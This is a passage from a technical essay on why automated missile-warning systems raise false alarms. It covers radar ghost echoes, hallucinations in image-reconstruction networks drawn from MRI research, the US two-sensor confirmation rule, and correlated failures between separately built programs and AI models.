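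If a car is 40 meters ahead of a radar and a guardrail runs 5 meters to the left of both, a pulse can travel straight to the car, bounce to the guardrail, and return from there. The return trip is 41.2 meters, the distance to the car's mirror image behind the rail. The radar halves the total path of 81.2 meters and places a ghost object 40.6 meters away. Because the echo arrives from 14 degrees to the left, the ghost appears almost 10 meters to the left of the car, behind the guardrail. The ghost moves with the car, so tracking does not remove it.

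In *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, Kweon and Monga (2026) identify ghosts by comparing the direction in which the pulse left with the direction from which the echo arrived. The two directions are the same for a direct echo but differ by 14 degrees for the ghost just described. In numerical experiments, their method estimated the directions much better than an earlier one, especially when signals were weak.

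Some ghosts would pass that check. If the pulse hits the guardrail on the way out and again on the way back, it leaves and returns in the same direction. *RISE* (2025), which uses a radar to map the inside of a room, includes these three-bounce paths. Its software assumes the nearest strong echo is the real person, then looks for ghosts at the distances and directions that geometry predicts. This could fail if furniture hid the person and the nearest strong echo was a ghost.

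Neither method uses a classifier trained on labeled ghosts. Researchers have built such classifiers for car radar, but no score appears to have been published for one on a missile-warning radar. Scores from city streets would be a poor guide, because a warning radar points at the open sky and its main reflecting surfaces are the ground and sea. Ghosts are also hard to identify for a network that examines each detection separately, because a ghost's echo comes from a real car and can look like one, and the best clue is often the position of the real car nearby.

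### What the remedies miss

Calibration adjusts a network's confidence to match how often it is right. One common method divides all the raw scores by the same number before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by 2 in the earlier example lowers the real missile's probability from 94 to 74 percent, but the gas well's probability also falls to 74 percent. The new figure may be closer to the network's actual accuracy on average, but it still does not separate the two objects. Calibration also depends on the mix of events, as the earlier base-rate example showed, and on the backgrounds in the test data.

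Some networks need this adjustment more than others. Fu and colleagues trained theirs to maximize the overlap between marked pixels and the labeled target. That goal is reasonable for outlining a target, but it does little to make the network's scores work as probabilities.

Detecting unfamiliar input addresses the gas well more directly. The software can check whether any raw score is high, instead of looking only at the differences between scores. The real missile's top score is 8 and the gas well's is 1, so a minimum of 4 would flag the gas well as unfamiliar. It would not flag the bright cloud with f = 20, whose score is extremely high. Other methods measure how far an input's features are from those in the training data and could catch that cloud. They would probably also flag a new type of missile, so an unfamiliar detection should be checked against more evidence rather than dismissed.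 These methods offer little protection against false data that look familiar, such as the simulated attack that reached NORAD's displays in 1979.

A network can also abstain, leaving doubtful cases to a person or another sensor. This works if the doubtful cases are few. If the software on the imagined sensor produced 4,000 false detections an hour and abstained on 5 percent of them, someone would have to examine one every 18 seconds. Abstaining later, on whole tracks, would be more practical. But abstaining cannot catch confident mistakes, because they are never passed on for review, and a crew with less than two minutes that waits for another opinion is choosing not to act during that time.

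Another possibility is to convert new images to resemble the training data. *Multi-Platform Methane Plume Detection via Model and Domain Adaptation* (2025) tried this with a detector trained on aircraft images, using a second network to make satellite images resemble them. The detector performed well on the converted images overall, but in one image the conversion strengthened a false signal from an asphalt road that it should have suppressed. Methane plumes differ from rocket plumes, but automating their detection poses a similar difficulty. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reports that false signals have so far prevented fully automated detection of gas plumes in operational use.

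Training on known false alarms is better supported by evidence. In ordinary training, the few background pixels that resemble targets have little influence among thousands of easy ones. *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement* (2026) adds a penalty for background pixels that score above a set confidence, and the penalty grows with the score. If its weight were the square of the score, a background pixel at 0.9 would count more than twice as much as one at 0.6. *From Points to Targets* (2026) similarly averages the training error over only the background pixels that are still difficult. On NUDT-SIRST, this produced far fewer false alarms than averaging over a wider set of pixels. It also kept the detection rate high under a limit of 20 false pixels per million, although that limit would still allow 72,000 false pixels an hour on the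 imagined sensor.

Developers can also choose difficult images before training starts. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026), a paper on small drones in thermal video, ranks images without a drone by the contrast of their brightest spots. For missile warning, this could be a practical way to choose training examples from the enormous number of images without a launch.

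All these training methods need examples of the false alarm, or of something much like it. For example, they could have taught a network to ignore the Moon only after it caused a false alarm in October 1960. They can also make a network miss real targets that resemble the false alarms. If the training data contain many bright cloud edges labeled as background and few launches near clouds, the network may give a low score to a missile plume as it emerges from a cloud.

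## Image-reconstruction networks that add objects the sensor did not record

An image-reconstruction network produces a new image, whereas a detection network only marks spots in an existing one. The reconstruction network may remove noise, add finer detail than the sensor's pixels can resolve (super-resolution), or build a whole picture from incomplete measurements. If the new image contains a bright point that was not in the scene, even a detector that works correctly will report it as a target.

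In imaging research, a point that a network adds to an image but the sensor did not record is called a hallucination. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from medical scanning, where researchers can compare a network's picture with a complete scan of the same patient. Error rates from hospitals are a poor guide to error rates on satellites, but the same mathematics applies to any sensor that records only part of the information in a scene.

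The public accounts of SBIRS, its false-track filter and the FORGE ground system discussed earlier do not describe a reconstruction network. The implications for missile warning therefore apply only if engineers place one ahead of the detector.

### Scenes that produce the same data

Researchers describe the task with the equation

y = Ax + e

where x is the true scene, written as a list of brightness values, A is the effect of the sensor, such as blurring or averaging, e is noise, and y is the recorded data. The network has to work backward from y to x.

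Often many scenes fit the same data. The null space of A is the set of changes to a scene that leave the data unchanged. If n is such a change, then An = 0, and

A(x + n) = Ax + An = Ax

Suppose a sensor records only the average brightness of two neighboring patches of the scene. If a noise-free reading is 10, the scene could be (10, 10), which is flat, or (0, 20), which has a bright point on the right. The difference between them, (−10, +10), averages to zero and so lies in the null space. A network trained on images of point targets may return (0, 20) because that scene looks more like its training data, in which case the bright point comes entirely from the training.

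A point added by the network is weak evidence that the scene contained one. The scene with a point and the scene without one are both certain to produce a reading of 10, so by Bayes' rule the reading does not change the odds between them. Suppose 90 percent of the training scenes with an average of 10 contained a point, but only one in 100,000 such scenes does in service. A network that returns a point whenever it receives a 10 would be right 90 percent of the time on scenes like those in its training data, but only once in 100,000 times in service.

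Prior knowledge can also give the right answer. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that incomplete data can determine a scene uniquely if the set of possible scenes is restricted enough. If every scene had a single bright point in the right-hand patch and nothing in the left, (0, 20) would be correct. Reconstruction methods depend on restrictions like this and fail when a scene does not meet them.

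A denoising network can create false points even if the sensor measures every pixel and the null space is empty. On the million-pixel sensor in the earlier example, about 1,350 noise readings in each image exceed three standard deviations, and a threshold of five standard deviations removes nearly all of them. Suppose a network reduces the background noise to a tenth of its former level but preserves one in a hundred of those spikes at full strength, as it would a target. The cleaned image then contains 13 or 14 false points, each at least 30 of the new standard deviations above the background. They would all pass a threshold of five standard deviations recalculated for the cleaned image.

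### Early evidence from medical scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, from broad patterns to fine edges, one line at a time. Recording fewer lines shortens the scan but leaves part of the image undetermined, which a network can fill in. A scan with fourfold acceleration records about a quarter of the lines.

By 2019, researchers knew that almost invisible changes to an image could make a classifier fail. Antun, Renna and colleagues, in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), found that image-reconstruction networks are typically unstable too, meaning that a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the picture. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) uses such changes to provoke hallucinations in current MRI networks. It also reproduces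 two examples from earlier research, in which one reconstruction added a fold to a brain and another removed the signs of torn knee cartilage.

To separate hallucinations from other errors, Bhadra and colleagues split each picture into a part that the data determine and a part in the null space, which the data do not determine. In the two-patch example, (0, 20) splits into (10, 10) and a null-space part of (−10, +10). Subtracting the null-space part of the true object from that of the reconstruction gives a "hallucination map", which shows the errors that come from the method's assumptions.

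In a test on simulated MRI data with a third of the usual lines, a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, was trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. On 69 new adult images, its reconstructions contained visibly less hallucination than those of two methods that had not learned from brain scans. On 69 images of children from an epilepsy dataset, made with different scanners, its hallucinations were comparable to those of the other methods, and its reconstructions included false structures. This kind of difference between training and test data, called distribution shift, also affects detection networks.

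*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition that tested networks on real brain scans. The organizers held back 894 complete scans, gave participants versions with data removed to simulate fourfold or eightfold acceleration, and received 19 submissions from eight groups. Six radiologists then compared images from the top three entries in each track with the complete scans.

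One medical-imaging network produced a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another added a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft. Some networks turned an abnormality into a normal-looking structure, such as a fold or a vessel. Several radiologists said that none of the images they saw at eightfold acceleration would be acceptable.

A third track used scanners from manufacturers that were missing from the training data. One manufacturer's scanner automatically discarded some extra samples that the others kept in their files. This small difference made many of the networks unusable without modification. A software update could change a warning satellite's data in a similar way, even if the scene and the detector stayed the same.

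### Why a sharper picture can be less faithful

In the fastMRI challenge, images with hallucinated features scored high on the structural similarity index, the measure the organizers used to choose finalists. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method for detecting these features.

A small false object can easily go unnoticed in a score for the whole image. Suppose a million-pixel image has noise of 1 unit, which gives a mean squared error of 1. A network reduces the noise to 0.1 units, which lowers the error to 0.01, but the network also adds ten false points of 20 units each. Those points add 10 × 20² ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.004 to the error, for a total of 0.014. The error has fallen by almost 99 percent, although the image now contains ten false targets.

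A more realistic reconstruction can also be less accurate. For example, suppose a two-pixel scene with an average brightness of 10 contains one bright point, which is equally likely to be on the left (20, 0) or the right (0, 20). The safest answer is (10, 10), a blur that matches no real scene but always has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. A network that always returns (0, 20) produces a realistic picture, but it is right only half the time. Its squared error is 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, so its average error is 400, twice that of the blur.

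*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) relates hallucinations to a general trade-off between realism and low error, which Blau and Michaeli demonstrated in 2018. Training a network to produce realistic pictures favors one sharp possibility, even when an average of the possibilities would have a smaller error. Averaging blurs the detail, which also shows viewers that it is uncertain.

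Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical study of a commercial method for faster MRI scans. Image quality matched or exceeded the standard scan's in 95.7 percent of the sequences, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences. The 84.8 percent figure covers artifacts of every kind, so convincing false lesions were presumably much rarer. In two patients, the new artifacts could have been mistaken for disease.

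Experience with other scans is mixed. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of low-radiation X-ray scans, warns that small, faint lesions can become harder to see at very low doses even when the measured noise looks good. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* notes that removing noise can expose artifacts that the noise would normally hide, leading to false positives. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* reports that two of three readers thought super-resolution depicted tiny brain bleeds better. The third saw no significant improvement in the bleeds and noticed more artifacts.

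### Limits that better training cannot remove

*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) identifies distribution shift as one cause of hallucinations. More varied training data can reduce that problem. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Troublesome Kernel* why hallucinations can also occur on familiar kinds of images. "Kernel" is another word for the null space.

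They show that a method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from it to another. In the two-patch example, a network that perfectly reconstructs (0, 20) from a reading of 10 must also return (0, 20) when the true scene is flat, because it receives the same reading.

Another result is that methods that perform too well on two or more images can hallucinate or become unstable. Suppose a flat scene, (10, 10), gives a reading of 10.0 and a scene with a bright point, (0, 20.2), gives 10.1. A network that reconstructs both correctly must raise the right-hand patch from 10 to 20.2 when the reading rises by only 0.1, so noise of 0.1 could make a bright point appear. A more stable network would avoid the jump but get at least one of the scenes wrong. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that such errors, where they occur, are not rare events and that standard training may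 encourage them.

Iagaru and colleagues turn this theory into limits that engineers can estimate. They consider all realistic scenes that could have produced the same data, allowing for noise, and measure the largest difference between any two. No method can guarantee an error smaller than half that difference. In the two-patch example without noise, the right-hand patch can have any brightness from 0 to 20. A network that returns 10 is wrong by at most 10, while one that returns 20 could be wrong by 20.

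Some hallucination is provably unavoidable for any reconstruction method that produces realistic pictures, matches the data, and gives nearly the same answer each time. Such a method will get a detail wrong in at least one scene. Adding noise during training, a common way to make networks more stable, does not remove this limit.

The theorem does not give the frequency of such errors, and its false details include missing objects as well as invented ones. A designer could therefore make a network return the flat scene whenever the data are ambiguous. The network would then invent fewer targets but erase more real ones, much as a higher detection threshold does.

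To test the theory, Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits and trained networks to restore them, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, the network restored all of the first 100 test images correctly, including the digits it had never seen, because no two digits in the collection shrank to the same image. Networks trained with noise produced false digits, and more of them at the higher noise level. One turned a 4 into a 9. When the researchers shrank this false 9 and added each of 50 noise patterns in turn, the network restored a 9 every time, which showed that a network can give a consistent answer even when its original reconstruction was wrong.

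The same study shows that the null space can hide some objects but not others. At eightfold MRI acceleration, the researchers could add a cyst to a brain image with almost no effect on the data, and a U-Net's reconstruction did not show it. A mass from another scan could not be hidden this way because it left a clear trace in the data. A method that matched the data therefore could not have added that mass when reconstructing a scan without one.

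A similar division appeared in pictures from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation satellite. The reconstruction method was a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. It reduced the pixel size from 10 meters to 2.5. No method could determine from the original data whether certain buildings were in good or bad condition. But removing a whole group of houses would have changed the data noticeably, so any reconstruction that matched the data would have to show something like those houses there.

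The diffusion model also showed that a powerful generative model does not always produce the most striking detail. Its images tended to lie near the middle of the possible scenes, which kept the largest possible error low but made them less sharp.

### From a warm pixel to a false plume

If a warning system used the kind of super-resolution applied to Sentinel-2 images, each sensor pixel would become a block of 16 smaller ones. The sensor would supply one measurement for each block, and the model would have to fill in the other 15 values from its training.

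Suppose noise in the sensor is 1 unit and the detection threshold is 5. A thin sunlit cloud raises one sensor pixel by 3 units, too little for a detection. Spread evenly over the block, the extra signal adds 3 units to each small pixel. A network trained on launches might instead concentrate it in a single small pixel, which then rises by 48 units:

average increase = (48 + 15 × 0) ÷ 16 = 3

The new image still matches the data exactly, but it contains a compact bright point far above the threshold. Software later in the processing chain might classify the point as a distant plume because it has the brightness and shape of one. If the network added similar points to the next few images of the cloud, the tracker could join them into a false track.

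The example also shows that a network cannot turn an ordinary cold pixel into a strong heat source while still matching the data, because the average would change. The most likely false targets would therefore come from real but diffuse heat, such as cloud, fires or warm ground. A detector that averaged the brightness over each block would still find an increase of only 3 units and would reject the point.

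A network could also hide a real launch, which could be just as serious. If it was trained mostly on images without launches, it might spread a faint plume over the whole block and make it look like cloud. The fastMRI networks produced a comparable error when they turned abnormalities into normal anatomy.

Reconstruction is harder to justify in automatic warning than in medicine. A radiologist has to look at a picture, so a clearer one can help, but a detection program can work on the original data, and processing cannot add information about the scene that the sensor failed to record. Reconstruction could still help a simple detector by correcting a known blur, or help an operator inspect an alarm. But an apparent gain in sensitivity might come from assumptions built into the network, so its developers would have to show that it detected more real launches at the same false-alarm rate.

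### Checks on the reconstructed image

One check is to pass the reconstructed image back through a model of the sensor and compare the result with the recorded data. Suppose the sensor averages two pixels and records 10. A reconstruction of (0, 30) fails the check because its average is 15, but (0, 20) passes whether or not the scene contained a bright point. Bhadra and colleagues explain that enforcing agreement with the data corrects errors in the measured part of an image but not those in the null space, the part the sensor does not measure.

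A hallucination map would show objects the network added, but calculating it requires the true scene. Developers have the true scene in simulations and complete medical scans, while a crew with a live warning does not.

Keeping the unprocessed data is more useful. Software could require that every point in the reconstructed image also have enough signal in the original. In the cloud example, it would find 3 units and report no detection. This would sacrifice some of the extra sensitivity that engineers might have wanted from the network, but that sensitivity also produces the false points. Operators with access to the original image would see only a slightly warm pixel, so they would know that the sharp point was unsupported but not what was there.

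Another approach is to produce several reconstructions from the same data, which a diffusion model can do by starting from different random noise each time. If half the reconstructions show a point on the left and half show it on the right, a map of the variation between them marks both locations as uncertain.

However, the variation reflects only the possibilities that the model has learned. Suppose 99 percent of the training scenes that fit the data had a point on the right. Even if the model sampled those scenes in the right proportions, ten reconstructions would all show the point about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.90). An uncertainty map would then be blank at that point, even if the point was false. Repeated sampling can expose only errors that change with the random starting point, which *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*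 distinguishes from systematic errors that recur.

In some of the Sentinel-2 tests, the diffusion model produced images that all differed from one another and from the scene the researchers assumed to be true. Iagaru and colleagues warn that badly calibrated uncertainty scores can make hallucinations look like high-confidence features. Sampling also takes time because each image needs a separate run of the model.

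They propose testing a particular detail instead. An analyst removes a suspicious object from the reconstruction, or adds one that might be missing, making only changes that the sensor could barely register. If the altered picture is also realistic, the data cannot show whether the object exists. Software could run a simple version of this test on a missile detection by erasing the bright point, spreading its signal over the block and checking whether the result still fits the data.

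This test requires an accurate, linear model of the sensor, in which the effects of separate objects add up. On a satellite, errors in the assumed blur or pointing could make a false point look well supported. The test also requires someone to choose a realistic alternative, such as sunlit cloud, which is an easy choice now but might not have occurred to an engineer before 1983.

Developers can also limit what the network may add. The strictest rule is to add nothing in the null space, which in the two-patch example means always returning (10, 10). This prevents invented points but gives up super-resolution. A looser rule could let the network sharpen edges but not create a compact peak without enough signal in the original data. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) instead changes the steps in which a diffusion model applies its learned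 assumptions. Its tests used ordinary photographs, including faces, so they offer little evidence about infrared images of the Earth.

None of these remedies supplies the missing information, which has to come from another measurement. Suppose the sensor averages patches 1 and 2 in the first image, then shifts by one patch and averages patches 2 and 3 in the second. A flat scene, (10, 10, 10), gives readings of 10 and 10. A scene with a point, (0, 20, 10), gives 10 and 15. The second image therefore distinguishes the two scenes, if the software knows the shift accurately and the scene has not changed between images. The doctors in the clinical study similarly resolved their doubtful cases by checking other scans of the same patients, which showed no lesions.

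## The rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack

Dual phenomenology is the US practice of requiring both infrared and radar sensors to confirm an attack. It works because most causes of false detections affect only one kind of sensor. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. The Moon returns a radar echo but doesn't produce the infrared signal of a burning rocket engine.

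Sources describe the rule differently. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat, and an airborne sensor can replace the ground radar. Richter and Tom describe the rule as a condition for retaliation. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyzes lets a unit release a notification based on one sensor's data. These accounts are compatible if one sensor is enough to alert crews but commanders need two before they treat the event as an attack.

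No public record shows how often infrared and radar warnings have been wrong at the same time, so estimates of that risk have to draw on experiments with ordinary software, car sensors and other kinds of AI. These experiments are good evidence that supposedly independent systems share errors, but they don't reliably indicate how often warning systems would.

### The time each stage leaves

Satellites detect a launch within seconds and track the missile while its engines burn, as Sankaran explains in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019). NORAD assesses the satellite and radar data in light of the political and military situation, then passes its assessment up the chain of command.

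The table compares two missiles. For the first, which flies over the Pole, it uses the earlier estimates of 27 minutes' warning from satellites and 15 from radar. For the second, it uses the shortest flight time Sankaran mentions, eight minutes, which might apply to a missile fired from a submarine near the coast. The times for the human steps are invented, and so is the two-minute gap between satellite and radar detection of the submarine missile.

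| Event | Minutes left, missile over the Pole | Minutes left, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the engine | 27 | 8 |
| Radar detects the missile | 15 | 6 |
| Radar crew reports, two minutes later | 13 | 4 |
| NORAD and senior officers finish their assessment, three minutes later | 10 | 1 |

Waiting for the radar takes 12 of the 27 minutes in the polar case, but it lets officers check the satellite's report. Software can use the satellite's track to predict when and where the radar should detect the missile. An echo at that time and place is strong confirmation. If a working radar has found nothing by then, officers have good evidence that the satellite's report was false.

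By the time the president hears of an attack, there may be little left to judge. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Sankaran would like an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, to look for evidence that an alarm is false. Few serious false alarms are on public record, and they had very different causes, so they would make a small training set.

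### Threats that only one kind of sensor can detect

Early in a missile's flight, only the satellites can detect it. After its engine stops, satellites that detect exhaust plumes lose track of it, and only the radars can follow it. The rule therefore depends on the missile passing through areas that both systems cover.

The instruction rates infrared and radar coverage separately. A system is "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come, "yellow" if it covers at least 25 percent, and "red" below that. Two green systems could each miss a different quarter of the area, leaving only half of it covered by both.

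Cruise missiles and bombers are harder to confirm. Richter and Tom note that they emit much weaker infrared signals than ballistic missiles. They can also fly low enough to stay below a radar's horizon:

distance to horizon ≈ √(2 × Earth's radius × height)

A radar at ground level can detect a cruise missile flying 50 meters above flat ground or sea only within about 25 kilometers. At 900 kilometers an hour, the missile would cover that distance in 100 seconds. If the satellites had missed it, commanders would have to choose between acting on the radar alone and waiting for the first explosion.

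Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack also makes the system miss more real missiles. If each sensor independently detects 95 percent of them, both detect only about 90 percent. This matters more in an attack with one or two missiles than in a large attack, where both sensors need to detect only some of the same missiles.

### Faster warnings for regional commanders

The "assured" warnings for regional commanders rely mainly on satellites. They are designed to arrive quickly, even if that means more false reports. In 2011, Army ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received satellite data directly, so they could warn local forces without waiting for a center in the United States.

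The unit that detects a launch reports immediately by voice whether there is one missile or several and which country they came from. The Missile Warning Center then checks the report and gives a corrected summary. A false report may send troops to shelters for a few minutes, which is reasonable if it allows them to be warned of a real missile in time.

For full regional coverage, the instruction requires two satellites to view the whole area from different angles. Like the Soviet Union's second viewing angle, this "stereo" view can expose glare, but it is not dual phenomenology because both sensors are infrared. The same processing error could affect both.

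Hayes worries about regional warnings that concern a nuclear-armed country. The regional and strategic systems share satellites and ground stations, so one false detection can enter both. He argues that US warning is now so centralized that a regional event could escalate within minutes, whereas the looser regional commands of the 1980s might have contained it.

### How often two false warnings would coincide

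Suppose an infrared system and a radar system each produce one false warning a year, and each warning lasts ten minutes. If the warnings are independent, they overlap whenever one starts within ten minutes before or after the other, a window of 20 minutes. The rate is

joint false warnings per year = r₁ × r₂ × (t₁ + t₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates and t₁ and t₂ are the durations in years. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the result is 1 × 1 × 20 ÷ 526,000, or about one joint false warning in 26,000 years. Officers would reject many of those because the two reports would disagree about where the missile was. If one pair in ten happened to match, a convincing one would occur about once in 260,000 years.

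Suppose 1 percent of the infrared system's false warnings have a cause that also produces a false warning in the radar system. These shared causes alone would produce 0.01 joint false warnings a year, or one a century. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together.

| Share of one system's false warnings that also affect the other | Average time between joint false warnings |
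|---|---|
| None | 26,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,200 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 960 years |
| 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 1 in 10 | 10 years |

Improving the two systems separately does little to prevent false warnings from a shared cause. If engineers cut each system's independent false warnings tenfold, chance overlaps would fall to one in 2.6 million years, but the shared cause would still produce a joint false warning every century. Crews would not learn of the problem from experience in time either, because they would wait a century on average for the first example.

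A shared cause also makes confirmation weaker evidence that an alarm is real. In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm that passed a second, independent check had about a 91 percent chance of being real. If a shared cause makes 1 percent of the first check's false alarms also pass the second, that chance falls to about 47 percent.

Some common causes arise downstream of the sensors, as with the false data on NORAD's displays in 1979 and 1980. Such a fault could put matching infrared and radar reports on the same screen, and officers would have to contact the sensor sites to learn that neither had detected anything. Other common causes are real objects. The Soviet training missile of March 1980 had a burning engine and could reflect radar waves, so two sensors could correctly confirm the missile without showing whether it was part of an attack.

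Research on self-driving cars describes similar failures. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software can freeze or delay data from several sensors before combining them, and a calibration error can shift positions while every sensor still appears to be working. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a case in which radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, both miss the same stationary object. Algorithms for both sensors can have trouble separating stationary objects from the background. Sensors that use different physical principles are less likely to fail together in this way, but they still can.

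Safety engineers can easily leave links between sensor failures out of a calculation. A fault tree, a standard diagram of how component failures combine, treats the basic failures as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) proposes diagrams that can include a shared cause, such as weather that affects two sensors, but only if the engineer has identified it.

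### The same mistakes in 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each result. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

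Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile-defense problem. Each program read simulated radar echoes, determined whether they came from a threat, and signaled whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. After passing 200 trial cases, every program ran on the same one million random tests.

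Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests and one from California failed 936. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice expected by chance.

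About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three radar points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

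The experiment covered one problem, with short programs written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of voting software objected to the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that calculations based on independence could overstate the method's reliability, not that the method was useless.

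In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding tools. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the AI model or programming language did not eliminate the shared failures. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

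Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. Slightly less than a third of the groups failed any tests, but those groups averaged about 416 failures each. This pattern suggests that voting removed most mistakes made by only one program in a group, but not those that programs shared.

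### Correlated errors in trained models

Neural networks of different designs can make the same mistakes. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten very different models, most of them neural networks, to identify land cover in an aerial image recorded in many wavelengths of light. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 pixels, about 3 percent of the test set, in each of five repetitions. Most of these errors confused the same two classes, which looked too similar in the recorded wavelengths.

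This result favors a second kind of sensor over a second algorithm. If the recorded data do not distinguish two things, another network trained on the same data probably won't either, while a sensor that measures something else might. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, express the limit as a formula for several detectors used together:

share all get right ≤ share the combined system gets right ≤ share at least one gets right

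Suppose two detectors examine the same 100 objects. Both are wrong about three, and they disagree about another nine, with one right and the other wrong each time. The combined system will be right about 88 to 97 objects, depending on how it resolves the disagreements. No voting rule can correct the three shared errors, which may include false detections.

Most other recent measurements concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same company or were more accurate. In one dataset, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

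In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and calculated that their errors were as varied as those of fewer than three independent models.

These figures probably overstate how much the errors of an infrared model and a radar model overlap, because the language models in each test read the same questions, while the two kinds of warning sensor measure different things. No published test appears to compare the errors of infrared and radar warning models.

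### How an infrared model and a radar model could share an error

Models trained on the same public dataset, or built on the same large general-purpose model, can have correlated errors even if different companies make them, according to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Missile warning could have another source of correlated errors. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack by missile, so developers of the models for both kinds of sensor would probably rely on simulations and on a threat library, a database of foreign missiles' speeds, engine burn times and radar reflections.

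Suppose the library leaves out a new civilian space rocket that climbs much like an intercontinental missile. A simulator uses the library to produce heat signals for training the infrared model and flight paths for training the radar model. When the new rocket launches, both models classify it as a missile, the infrared model from its burn and the radar model from its climb, because neither was trained on an example of that rocket labeled as harmless.

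Training labels can also link the two sensors' errors. Developers need to know which old radar tracks were missiles, and the easiest way to find out is to check whether a satellite reported a launch at the time. If the satellite system had mistaken some space rockets for missiles, the radar model would learn the same mistake.

The systems can also become linked in operation. A satellite report may direct the radar to an area, where the radar may lower its detection threshold to find a faint target. If the radar searches 1,000 positions, lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to four raises the chance that noise crosses it somewhere from about 0.03 percent to about 3 percent. The radar is then about 110 times as likely to "confirm" a false satellite report by accident.

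Shared training has less effect when there is nothing for the radar to detect. An infrared model might mistake a sunlit cloud for a launch, but a radar model trained in the same simulator could make the same error only if the radar picked up an echo. The greater danger is that both models will misclassify an object that both sensors detect, such as a space rocket, a falling rocket stage or a test missile.

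### What fusion gains and what it can hide

Software that fuses the data from both sensors can detect targets that separate checks would miss. Suppose a faint missile raises each sensor's reading by four standard deviations on average, and the noise in the two sensors is independent. Adding the readings doubles the signal but increases the noise by a factor of only about 1.4, so the missile raises the sum by an average of 5.7 standard deviations. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the fused system detects the missile 74 percent of the time. A system with the same rate of false alarms from noise, but which requires each sensor to detect the missile separately, detects it 59 percent of the time.

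Fusion also keeps working when a sensor fails. Radars are at known locations, and an enemy might destroy them at the start of a war. The warning system could then never meet a strict two-sensor rule, but fusion software could continue with satellite data and assign a lower confidence level to each detection.

Richter and Tom object that fusing sensor data into one verdict can make it hard to trace a detection back to its sensors. Officers cannot apply dual phenomenology unless they know which sensor detected what. Under pressure, they may accept one high-confidence verdict in place of two independent ones.

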